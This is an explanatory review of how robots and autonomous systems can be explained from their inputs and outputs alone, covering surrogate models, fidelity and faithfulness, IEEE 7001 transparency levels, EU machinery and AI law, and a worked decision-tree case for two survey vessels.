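# Explaining robots and autonomous systems without access to their internal models, and what this does for industrial adoption

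## What it means to explain a robot without opening its software

An autonomous robot chooses its next action based on its sensor readings and its task, without a person steering each move. Warehouse carts, unmanned survey vessels and some factory arms work this way. The robot's autonomy software makes these choices using a policy, a rule written by programmers or learned from data that maps the robot's situation to an action. The state is the set of values that describe that situation at one moment, such as position, current task and whether an obstacle is present.

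Explaining a robot means answering questions about its choices, such as why it stopped, why it took a longer route, or what it would have done if the corridor had been clear. An engineer with the source code can look for the answers there, but operators, who supervise the robot and can intervene, often have no access to it. Even with access, reading the code helps little when the policy is a neural network, because the behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers. One line of research therefore compares the robot's inputs with its outputs and builds explanations from the patterns. The method is usually implemented as an explanation layer, separate software that reads the robot's data and never changes how the robot acts.

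### Where a "why did you do that?" can arise

Most robots divide a decision among several programs. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, describes the usual sequence in a self-driving car. Perception identifies the car's surroundings and position. Planning selects a route, then a driving behaviour such as a lane change, then an exact path. Control turns the path into steering and speed.

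Something can go wrong, or merely look odd, at any of these points. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, put a TIAGo, a wheeled home-assistance robot, through 20 situations in which a person might want an explanation. Sorted by stage of the decision, they include these:

- In sensing, the robot detects a person who could help it, but too briefly for a stable detection, so it never asks.
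- In the state, the robot has its own position wrong on its map and drives badly as a result.
- In task planning, the planner turns a request into a list of steps that does not fulfil it.
- In the choice of behaviour, people or objects moving through the room force the robot to drop its path and find another.
- In motor control, nothing has failed at all, and the user simply wonders why the robot moves at that speed.

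The person asking rarely knows which of these applies. A question such as "What happened?" or "Why didn't you bring it?" can concern a bad plan, a blocked door or a robot that has lost track of its position. HEXAR identifies which module the question concerns and passes the question to an explainer built for that module. It chose the correct module in 179 of 180 tests. In the one error, the plan had left out a trip to the living room. Someone asked why the robot had not gone there, and HEXAR sent the question to the navigation explainer, which could not answer it.

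Some newer systems replace most of the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into planned motion. They have no intermediate plan to inspect, and Kuznietsov and colleagues note that errors are easier to trace in modular systems.

### The basic distinctions

A model-specific explanation method relies on the structure of one kind of decision program. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for behaviour trees, the branching structures of conditions and actions that many robots run. Its algorithm combines the tree with what the designers know about the robot's state and decisions to build a causal model, which shows which conditions bring about which actions. This gives causal claims a firm basis, but the method requires a robot that runs a behaviour tree and someone with permission to inspect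 it.

A model-agnostic method needs only a system's inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which covers more than 250 papers on agents that learn by trial and error, describes such methods as working from observed behaviour or through a surrogate model, a simple, readable model that imitates the original. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers also use "surrogate" to mean a fast stand-in for a slow simulation. That kind of surrogate may be as opaque as any neural network.

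Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as a cart stopping because a pallet blocked the aisle. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the cart stops for anything within a metre and otherwise takes the shortest route. Some explanations fall between the two. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, use four levels: a single state, its neighbourhood, a wider region and the full range of states.

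Finally, an explanation can come from analysing a policy after it is finished, or the policy can be readable by design, for example as a short list of rules. Methods that analyse a finished policy are not always model-agnostic. The behaviour-tree algorithm, for instance, explains a finished robot but needs access to its software. Among works on readable policies, Saulières counts 54 that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one.

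Researchers disagree about whether making a controller readable reduces its performance. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) states that extracting a readable controller from a neural network typically does reduce performance, while Kuznietsov and colleagues allow that the trade-off may not exist. The dispute hardly matters to someone buying a finished robot, because the manufacturer has already chosen the controller. Readability also does not guarantee that anyone will understand the behaviour. Palar and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz system, whose few simple equations produce chaotic, counterintuitive results.

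### Three grades of access

"Model-agnostic" sounds like a single condition, but it covers three quite different ones.

An analyst who has only records sees a log of the states the robot met and the actions it took, pairs $(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \ldots$, and cannot request more. An analyst who can run test queries picks any state $s$, including one the robot has never met, submits it to the policy $\pi$ and observes the action $\pi(s)$. An analyst with a simulator runs the policy in an artificial world where each action changes the next state, and can therefore alter the surroundings and rerun the whole episode.

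| Family of method | Least access it needs |
|---|---|
| Fitting a surrogate model once to a log | Records |
| Having a language model summarise logs | Records |
| Scoring how much each input contributed to the policy's own decision, as LIME and SHAP do | Test queries |
| Searching for a small change to one state that would flip the action | Test queries |
| Letting a surrogate act, then correcting it with the robot's own choices | Test queries, plus a world to act in |
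| Removing objects or rolling back time, then rerunning | Simulator |

Logs record only what happened, so if two conditions always occurred together, analysing the log alone cannot show which one mattered. A common workaround is to fit a surrogate model to the log and query it freely, as Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) did for survey vessels in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*. The answers describe the surrogate, and they apply to the robot only to the extent that both make decisions for the same reasons.

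Papers do not always make clear which grade of access they need. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as requiring only observed states and actions. Its first step uses an algorithm called DAgger to fit a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, to the agent's policy. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that DAgger lets the learner act, records the states it reaches, and collects the expert's action for each of them. Here the expert is the agent under study, so the method needs a way to query that agent about situations it did not choose to enter, which old logs cannot provide. Fitting the tree once to a fixed log would require only records, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a learner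 trained this way drifts, when acting on its own, into states that the original demonstrations never covered.

Test queries also leave a gap, because an explainer that closely matches the controller state by state can still send the robot somewhere else. A slightly wrong steering command puts the robot in a slightly different place, which changes the next command. Yin and colleagues address this in two stages. They first sample states $X_m$, submit them to the controller $u$, and train a readable explainer $\hat{u}$ to make the total error $\sum_m (u(X_m) - \hat{u}(X_m))^2$ small. This stage needs only test queries. For a local explanation, they can then let the controller and the explainer each drive the simulated system from the same starting state and also penalise the difference between the two paths, $\sum_t (x(t) - \hat{x}(t))^2$.

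With a simulator, researchers can also experiment on the scene. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, study a simulated car with a neural controller that crashes on a track with 15 to 19 obstacles. Their program removes obstacles and reruns the drive until the crash no longer happens. In their worked example, removing obstacle 3 alone changes nothing, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, even though the car hits neither of them. Researchers could not have learned this from a log of the crash. But the method requires many simulation runs, between 52 and 2,305 depending on the track and the number of obstacles.

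Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues used a related method earlier, in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). Their program rewinds a drive to a moment before the action being explained, simulates many ways the drive could continue, and ranks possible causes by how closely each correlates with the action across these simulations. It does not need the vehicle's code, but it needs a model that can predict how the vehicle and the surrounding traffic will move. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) lists the need for a simulator as a limitation of such methods. A buyer who wanted to rerun a purchased robot's actual policy would also need the vendor to supply that policy in a form that runs in the simulator.

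### Why a buyer may have only the outside

Manufacturers tend not to share their control software. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* quotes a specialist at that German logistics institute who describes automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts of factories and warehouses, as standalone systems with proprietary control. The same article reports that carmakers tend to run vehicles from many manufacturers at once. Even the manufacturer may not know how the whole system works, because opaque components often come from a third party, as Yaacov and colleagues observe.

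The industry's shared interface for mixed fleets is VDA 5050. The German carmakers' association, VDA (2026), released version 3.0 in April. According to VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control*, it carries job and status data between a central control system and the robots. This lets one system run many makes of robot, but job and status data give little insight into how each robot decides.

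Open-RMF, open-source software for coordinating robots of different makes in one building, shows how limited an outside view of a robot can be. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* distinguishes fleets that accept full control, "traffic light" fleets and read-only fleets. Traffic-light robots accept only pause and resume commands from Open-RMF, and according to a reply in the project's forum, *Feature and limitation of traffic-light adapter*, every robot interface that needed this treatment was proprietary. For read-only fleets, according to OSRF's *Read-only Fleet Integration*, the manager reports where its robots are and where they are heading but offers no control. This is records-only access. A log of positions and destinations can support an account of what a robot did, but without sensor readings it does little to explain why.

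A buyer with better access to a robot's internals may still prefer not to rely on it. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, explains that users choose the standard because it avoids lock-in to one vendor. An explanation tool that depends on one vendor's internals would bring back some of that lock-in.

Frequent software updates are another reason to explain a robot without opening its software. Gavriilidis and colleagues, who worked with the marine software firm SeeByte, report that commercial developers keep adding behaviours and states for new customers, so an explanation module needs continuous updating too. The evidence is one team's experience, though the claim is unsurprising. Model-agnostic methods also need updating, since a surrogate model fitted to the old software describes how the robot behaved before the change. But they are easier to update, because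 developers can collect new data and refit the surrogate instead of studying the new code and rewriting the explainer by hand.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation produced without access to a robot's software can easily sound right and be wrong, so the field needs separate terms for three qualities. Fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the robot, which researchers can measure by comparing the two on new cases. Faithfulness is how well an explanation names the factors that drove the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the person who hears it. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that the explanation attached to a system's output "may not accurately reflect the causal chain" behind it.

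Some methods lean towards plausibility by design. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, had an expert watch videos of autonomous vehicles' missions and give reasons aloud, then turned the commentary into a decision tree that answers operators' questions. This works with any autonomy software and needs no access to it, but the answers reflect the expert's understanding of the vehicle. Because the expert came from the same group as the operators, the team expected the answers to match how operators already understood the vehicle, which makes an error in that shared understanding hard to notice. Language models pose a similar risk. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, caution that a model without the relevant logs may produce plausible text unrelated to what the robot did.

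Logs alone do not remove the risk of a plausible but false explanation. In one of the HEXAR tests, the robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was on its charger, which disables autonomous driving. A comparison system, which ran every explainer and had a language model merge the results, gave that reason but also said the plan was wrong because it skipped the kitchen where the coffee was. The plan was fine, but a listener would have had no reason to doubt the added claim. Across 180 explanations, this system included the true cause 92% of the time and a false statement 32% of the time, compared with 97% and 7% for HEXAR. Three of the paper's co-authors labelled the explanations blind, with very little disagreement. The tests used a single robot in a single apartment.

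A small change to the charger example shows how fidelity differs from faithfulness. Suppose the robot's log shows it on its charger whenever its battery is low, and at no other time. A surrogate fitted to the log could learn the rule "if the battery is low, stay put". The rule would match every recorded action, so its fidelity on the log would be perfect, and most people would find it sensible. But it would be false, because the robot stays put only because it is plugged in, and would drive off if it were unplugged with a low battery. A single test query with the battery set to low and the charger disconnected would expose the mistake, which the log can't do because it doesn't contain that combination.

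## Deciding who needs an explanation and what standards and law require

The false rule about the low battery would harm some listeners more than others. An operator who hears it leaves the robot to charge, which does little damage. A maintenance engineer may replace a healthy battery, and an accident investigator may record a false cause. Before choosing an explanation method, a buyer therefore has to decide who will question the robot, what they will ask and how sure they need to be of the answer. Each requirement also needs a test, or the buyer and the supplier will argue about whether the robot meets it.

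### When people want an explanation

People mainly want a robot to explain itself when it fails or surprises them. For *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos of people interacting with robots in seven kinds of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks beyond the robot's abilities. Participants indicated whether and how the robot should communicate. An explanation of why the robot had acted as it did ranked among the top two responses in every situation except normal, successful operation. Other responses, such as an apology or a request for help, suited far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant link between these preferences and personal factors such as general attitude to robots. Designers can probably start with rules based on the situation, such as "explain every unplanned stop", and leave personalisation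 for later.

*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports an online experiment in which 372 people watched Baxter, a two-armed robot, fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The six versions differed in how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. To the researchers' surprise, participants wanted an explanation in all six, though their questions depended on what they had seen. If the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. If it kept moving its arm, they asked what it was trying to do, and if it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. A stock message such as "handover failed" would not have answered most of these questions.

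*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports that people watching a robot help clean a kitchen wanted an explanation more when its action surprised them more. They preferred short explanations that gave the intention behind the confusing action and the relevant circumstances. The robot's software stores its intentions explicitly, so an explanation program can look them up, whereas a model-agnostic layer has to infer them from behaviour.

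This evidence comes from household or tabletop tasks, not from people who supervise robots for a living. An operator in charge of several vehicles for a whole shift may want fewer explanations. The findings still support a reasonable first requirement that systems show an explanation after failures and unexpected changes, and otherwise only on request.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

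Buyers can use IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, as a template. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft version, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of an action or decision, and come "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". A good manual counts because designers can be the source, but a plausible but false explanation does not. The draft uses "explainability" for the part of transparency that non-experts can access.

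The draft separates five groups of stakeholders, each with its own needs:

- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why.
- The general public and bystanders need to recognise that they are dealing with a machine, and to know what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests.
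- Accident investigators need to trace what happened and, ideally, how the system reached its decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also examine how the manufacturer manages quality and ethical risk.

For each group, a system scores from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property that defines a level. The table gives the draft's levels for users and investigators, as Winfield and colleagues abridged them for robots. The last column adds a judgement on whether an explanation layer could provide each level without access to the robot's internal software.

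| Group and level | What the draft requires | Can a model-agnostic layer provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users 1 | A manual setting out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Partly: tests of the robot can supply content |
| Users 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Partly: it needs a simulator or a surrogate model |
| Users 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | Yes, with inferred answers |
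| Users 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | Yes, with test queries or a surrogate model |
| Investigators 1 | A device that records and replays the robot's surroundings | Yes, with its own camera |
| Investigators 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Only if the robot exposes these data |
| Investigators 3 | The same log in an open or industry format, plus high-level decisions | Only if the robot reports its decisions |
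| Investigators 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well | No |
| Investigators 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log | It could supply similar tools, but level 5 also requires level 4 |

A robot at investigators' level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a manufacturer could offer a "why" function without an interactive manual. The drafting group set level 1 at what well-designed robots already offered and deliberately made the higher levels harder. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered users' levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art. That judgement is now dated, since systems such as HEXAR answer "why" questions about a real robot.

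IEEE approved the final standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022, and IEEE (2022) lists it as active. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the published version as having the same five groups, with five levels for each. The abridged draft left level 5 for users undefined, so the published text differs from the draft on at least that point. A contract should quote the published wording, which IEEE offers free through its GET program.

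A buyer learns very little if a supplier says only that a robot "complies with IEEE 7001". Under the draft standard, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and providing a user manual could be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues call such a statement misleading and recommend giving the score for every group. The draft has one procedure for scoring a finished system and another for specifying levels before design begins.

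Their example of a specification is for a fictional robot vacuum cleaner used in hospitals. Users get a manual and an interactive guide, but no "why" function, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators get a log of the robot's decisions without the reasons for them, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Writing down why a higher level is unnecessary is worth copying, because it makes the buyer consider that level before rejecting it.

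### Where an outside explanation falls short

IEEE 7001 lets the designer choose the technique, so a surrogate model can supply the function that tells users why the system did something, provided its answers are true. But an assessor who only checks that the function exists could pass one that gives wrong answers. Buyers should therefore run their own accuracy test as well.

People tend to ask a robot "What would you do if...?" about rare and dangerous events, where a surrogate model fitted to ordinary operation is least reliable. Winfield and colleagues give the example of someone asking a care robot what it would do if they fell. An explanation layer that cannot run test queries has to put this question to a surrogate model, and the log used to fit the surrogate may not contain a single fall.

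Investigators reach the limit at level 4, which requires logging the reasons for decisions. This takes access to processes inside the control system, which Winfield and colleagues note a robot's programming interface would not normally provide. An explanation layer could still write "obstacle ahead" beside each recorded stop, but that entry would be the layer's inference, and an investigator might mistake it for evidence of what the software had computed.

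Internal access is necessary here, but it may not be enough with a neural network. For a learned controller, a realistic version of level 4 might log what the robot detected, which options it considered and how it scored them. These records are real traces of the decision, but an engineer would still have to interpret them.

### Why an accident investigation needs records as well

An event data recorder does for a robot what a flight data recorder does for an aircraft. Winfield and colleagues consider accident investigation impossible without one, though the draft specifies its functions only in very general terms. In 2021 there was a standard for such recorders in road vehicles but none for robots in general. What the recorder stores is also important. According to the IEEE Standards Association, investigators could tell from the simple recorders in driverless cars what had gone wrong but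 not why.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe an imaginary warehouse accident that shows what a recorder needs to store. A forklift uses AI to detect imminent collisions and brake. One of the driver's colleagues steps out from behind some boxes, and the system fails to recognise the person and doesn't brake. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault.

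A level 2 log would let an investigator check whether the sensors had picked up the person. If they had, then to tell whether the software failed to recognise a human or recognised one and did not brake, the investigator would need a record of what it detected and decided. If recognition failed, the investigator would also need the software version and information about its training data, which no recorder on the forklift would normally hold.

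An explanation cannot replace these records, because nobody could check it without them. The explanation for the same event may also change if the supplier refits a surrogate model after the accident. Records alone are hard to use too, since a raw log can be very long and somebody has to interpret it. The drafting group disagreed about whether logs should include interpretation, because a system that interprets its own behaviour can introduce errors.

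The practical answer is to keep both and store them separately. The recorder should also save every explanation the operator saw at the time. If an operator let a vessel continue because of a reassuring but false explanation on the screen, that explanation is part of the cause of the accident.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. One of the safety requirements for manufacturers in Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) comes close to a duty to explain. Under section 1.1.6(g), manufacturers must adapt certain machines to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

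The duty is narrower than it first appears:

- It covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, and only "where relevant".
- It concerns planned actions. A machine that announces its next move meets the wording even if it cannot answer questions about the last one.
- It belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The section includes no test of whether the stated reason is true.

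The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A recital refers to machines that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous, which might suggest learning after delivery. Cristal Standards (2025), an industry blog, expects the term to cover most machine-learning components, even those that stop learning before delivery. On either reading, the duty probably does not cover a robot that follows fixed, hand-written rules, although its operators may find it just as puzzling.

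Model-agnostic methods could matter most to integrators, the firms that combine several makers' robots into one production line. The Regulation's definition of machinery includes assemblies arranged and controlled as a single whole. An integrator may therefore have a manufacturer's duties for the line without access to its robots' software. Observing the robots from outside may be its only way to explain their behavior to operators.

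Annex III also requires two kinds of record. Manufacturers of all machines with safety software must make it possible to log interventions and uploaded versions of that software, and to keep each log for five years. For self-evolving machines, they must also make it possible to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and to keep the data for one year. Both kinds of record are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions give operators, buyers and their insurers no right to see the records, so a buyer who wants access has to put it in the contract.

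A separate rule covers autonomous mobile machines, whether or not they learn. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. The function must also alert the supervisor when a situation requires intervention, and the machine must not operate while the function is off. The rule does not mention the reasons for the machine's actions.

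Buyers who plan to add an explanation layer later should check whether it would count as a substantial modification under the Regulation. The term covers changes that the manufacturer did not foresee and that create a new hazard or increase a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change must have the machine's conformity assessed again. A layer that only reads data should not count as a substantial modification, but this is harder to argue for a layer that can also send commands.

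### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. These can include AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Article 13, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It does not require a reason for each decision. Either an explanation layer or clear documentation could help a supplier meet the requirement.

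Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as the European Commission summarises it, the design of a high-risk system must let people oversee it. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The paper criticises the Act for placing this duty mainly on providers, when a system's design and the setting where it is used also cause the bias. Explanations can worsen this bias. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools led people to trust a model too much.

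The Act also requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system's operation and checking on it after sale, according to the text published by Better Regulation. A log entry such as "emergency stop at 14:02" could satisfy that wording without recording why the system stopped.

These duties no longer apply directly to machinery. In July 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which removed machinery from the products subject to the Act's own high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

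| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on communicating planned actions and keeping records |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for the sensitive uses it lists, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in the other products that remain directly subject to them |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

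Opinions differ on what this means for workers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, presents the change as a reorganisation of duties that spares manufacturers a double assessment. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Ståhl and Romani see two years of legal uncertainty. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. On either view, transparency and oversight requirements like those in Articles 13 and 14 belong in a 2027 buyer's purchase contract, because machinery law will not yet contain them.

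The amendments also affect explanation layers. AI used only for user assistance unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A layer that answers questions after a shift looks like user assistance, but the classification is much less clear if operators consult the layer before deciding whether to stop a robot near people.

### What ISO 10218 covers

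Many factory buyers will start from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete application, including the cell where the robot works. Both address physical safety through safe design, protective measures and information for users. A robot arm has to stop when a protective device triggers, but it can meet the standard without any explanation of why it took one path rather than another.

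ISO 10218 and IEEE 7001 therefore serve different purposes. In the hospital vacuum cleaner example, Winfield and colleagues list certification to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 as part of the evidence for safety certifiers, but it does not answer users' questions or give investigators the logs they need.

### Requirements for an inspection vessel

Suppose a wind-farm company is buying an uncrewed vessel to inspect turbine foundations. During a survey, the vessel leaves its planned line and heads for home. The Machinery Regulation does not cover this case because it excludes seagoing vessels and the machinery installed on board. The company can still write the Regulation's ideas and the IEEE levels into the contract. The table shows one way to do this.

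| Who asks | Typical question | Requirement | Who supplies it | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | "Why did you leave the line?" "What will you do if the radio link drops?" | A short text giving the intention and the condition behind it, shown after every unplanned change and on request, with inferred answers marked as such (users' levels 3 and 4) | Supplier of the explanation layer | Stage events with known causes and check that the answers name them |
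| Maintenance engineer | "Is a part failing, or is this normal behaviour?" | Time-stamped sensor readings, commands, actuator outputs and fault codes, plus the software version | Vessel manufacturer | Introduce a sensor fault and have an engineer find it from the log |
| Certifier | "What shows that the vessel is safe, and that the explanation layer cannot steer it?" | A technical specification, test results, and proof that the layer can only read data | Vessel manufacturer and layer supplier | Repeat a sample of the tests and try to send a command through the layer |
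| Investigator | "What happened, what did the software decide, and on what grounds?" | A protected recorder holding inputs, outputs, decisions and the software's own reasons (investigators' level 4), with the layer's explanations in a separate file | Vessel manufacturer | Reconstruct a staged near miss from the recorder alone |

IEEE 7001 has no group for maintenance engineers, although Winfield and colleagues point out that an engineer who repairs a robot needs a deeper understanding of it than an ordinary user does. The engineer's row therefore uses the level 2 data for investigators and adds the software version. The version also matters for the operator's row, so the company should repeat the staged events after every update.

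The contract must also specify how long the records are kept and who may read them. The Regulation's periods of one year for decision data and five years for software versions are a reasonable starting point. The company should add a right of access for itself and any investigator it appoints, which the Regulation would not provide even for a factory robot.

The manufacturer will most likely resist the requirement in the investigator's row, since logging the software's own reasons means exposing part of its control system. If it refuses, the company can accept level 3, which records decisions but not reasons, and state in the contract that any later account of the reasons will be an inference. A refusal would affect the operator's row less, because an explanation layer can meet that requirement from outside the control system.

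## Fitting a simple model to a robot's recorded behaviour

When an inspection vessel leaves its survey line, the operator wants to know why. A supplier without access to the vessel's software can record its behaviour on many missions, train a surrogate model to predict that behaviour from the vessel's state, and derive an explanation from the model. Gavriilidis and colleagues did this for two uncrewed vessels. Their study covers every step of the procedure and includes a case where the explanation was false.

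### Building a surrogate for two survey vessels

The two vessels, Heron and Philos, worked together on the Charles River in Boston. Heron carried out the objectives in the mission plan, while Philos looked for obstacles and notified Heron when it found one.

The team first decided to explain only the robot's choice among six behaviours: waiting, transit, survey, holding position, replanned transit and obstacle avoidance. A question about why it left the survey line concerns this choice. The surrogate cannot explain smaller decisions, such as a slight change of speed.

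The team then chose the features, the values from the vessel's state that the surrogate uses as inputs. They interviewed an expert from SeeByte, which developed the autonomy software, and drew a decision tree from the expert's account of how a vessel selects a behaviour. They settled on five features, each taking one of a few fixed values: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective had stayed the same, and whether the vessel had found an obstacle.

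The choice of features limits every later explanation. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier outline of the method, listed the battery among the vehicle's states. It is not one of the final five features, so the finished surrogate could never attribute a change of plan to a low battery. The method was also less independent of the manufacturer because the team, although they did not need the source code, had to interview someone who knew how the software worked. A buyer whose supplier refuses to help would have to interview an experienced operator instead.

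The team wrote a program to monitor eight data channels on the vessels during simulated missions. Ten missions, averaging 22.5 minutes each, produced 5,056 records. Each record held the five feature values and the vessel's behaviour at that moment.

The team then trained five kinds of model and tested each on records held back from training.

| Model | How it predicts a behaviour | Accuracy | Average recall | Training time |
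|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Follows a series of questions about the features | 89.8% | 85.0% | 25.1 s |
| Naive Bayes | Combines a separate probability for each feature | 82.5% | 86.2% | 0.1 s |
| K-nearest neighbours | Copies the most similar past records | 66.6% | 82.9% | 4.9 s |
| Support vector machine | Draws boundaries between the behaviours | 88.5% | 83.8% | 14.9 s |
| Neural network | Passes the features through layers of learned numbers | 89.9% | 85.0% | 147.9 s |

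Accuracy here means how closely the model matches the vessel's real behaviour. Recall is the share of one behaviour's records that the model identified, and average recall weights rare and common behaviours equally.

Gavriilidis and colleagues chose the decision tree and limited it to a depth of eight questions and 15 leaves, the end points where it gives a prediction. The neural network was less than a tenth of a percentage point more accurate and took about six times as long to train. But even the network trained in only two and a half minutes, so the tree's readability is a better reason to choose it than its speed.

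Accuracy alone may be the wrong basis for this choice. Naive Bayes was seven points less accurate than the tree but had slightly higher recall, and operators may care most about a rare behaviour such as obstacle avoidance. Accuracy also counts every record equally. The team collected roughly one record for every three seconds of mission time, so most records probably come from the middle of a long transit or survey, where prediction is easy. Operators tend to ask questions when the behaviour changes, so a supplier should report accuracy separately for the records just after each change.

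### How a decision tree turns records into reasons

*dtControl2+ε* (2026), a paper on representing controllers as decision trees, describes the usual algorithm for building such trees. If all the records show the same action, the algorithm creates a leaf with that action. Otherwise, it splits the records using the yes/no question that leaves the two groups least mixed, then repeats the process on each group.

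A made-up log of ten records from a survey vessel shows how this works.

| Number of records | Progress type | Obstacle found | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Travelling | No | Transit |
| 2 | Travelling | Yes | Avoid obstacle |
| 3 | Surveying | No | Survey |

A common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is

$$G = 1 - \sum_b p_b^2$$

where $p_b$ is the share of the group's records that show behaviour $b$. The impurity is 0 when all the records show the same behaviour. For the full log it is $1 - (0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.62$.

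Suppose the first question is whether the vessel has found an obstacle. This puts the two avoidance records in one group, with an impurity of 0, and leaves eight mixed records with an impurity of 0.47. The average, weighted by the size of the groups, is 0.38. If the first question is instead whether the progress type is "surveying", the three survey records form a pure group and the other seven have an impurity of 0.41, for an average of 0.29. That is lower, so this question goes at the top of the tree. A second question then separates the remaining records completely:

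```
Is the progress type "surveying"?
  yes -> survey (3 records)
  no  -> Has the vessel found an obstacle?
           yes -> avoid obstacle (2 records)
           no  -> transit (5 records)
```

To explain a decision, the explanation layer follows the path from the top of the tree to a leaf. For an avoidance record, the path contains two conditions: the vessel was not surveying, and it had found an obstacle. A short explanation would mention only the obstacle.

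The path comes from a log alone, so it shows association, not cause. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places association at the lowest of three levels of causal knowledge, below predicting the effects of an action and working out what would have happened otherwise. The impurity scores determine the order of the tree's questions, so that order does not show the order in which the vessel's software checked anything.

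The tree also makes predictions for situations that are not in the log. For example, it predicts that the vessel will continue surveying if it finds an obstacle during a survey. No record supports that prediction. None of the three survey records includes an obstacle, so the algorithm did not need to test for one on that branch.

### The false explanation in Scenario 3

Gavriilidis and colleagues present four moments from one mission, with their system's explanation of each. Three of the explanations are correct. In Scenario 3, Philos had already started its survey, but its progress type had not yet changed to the value that marks a survey. The tree predicted transit, and the system's explanation was, incorrectly, that Philos was "moving towards the objective area to perform a survey".

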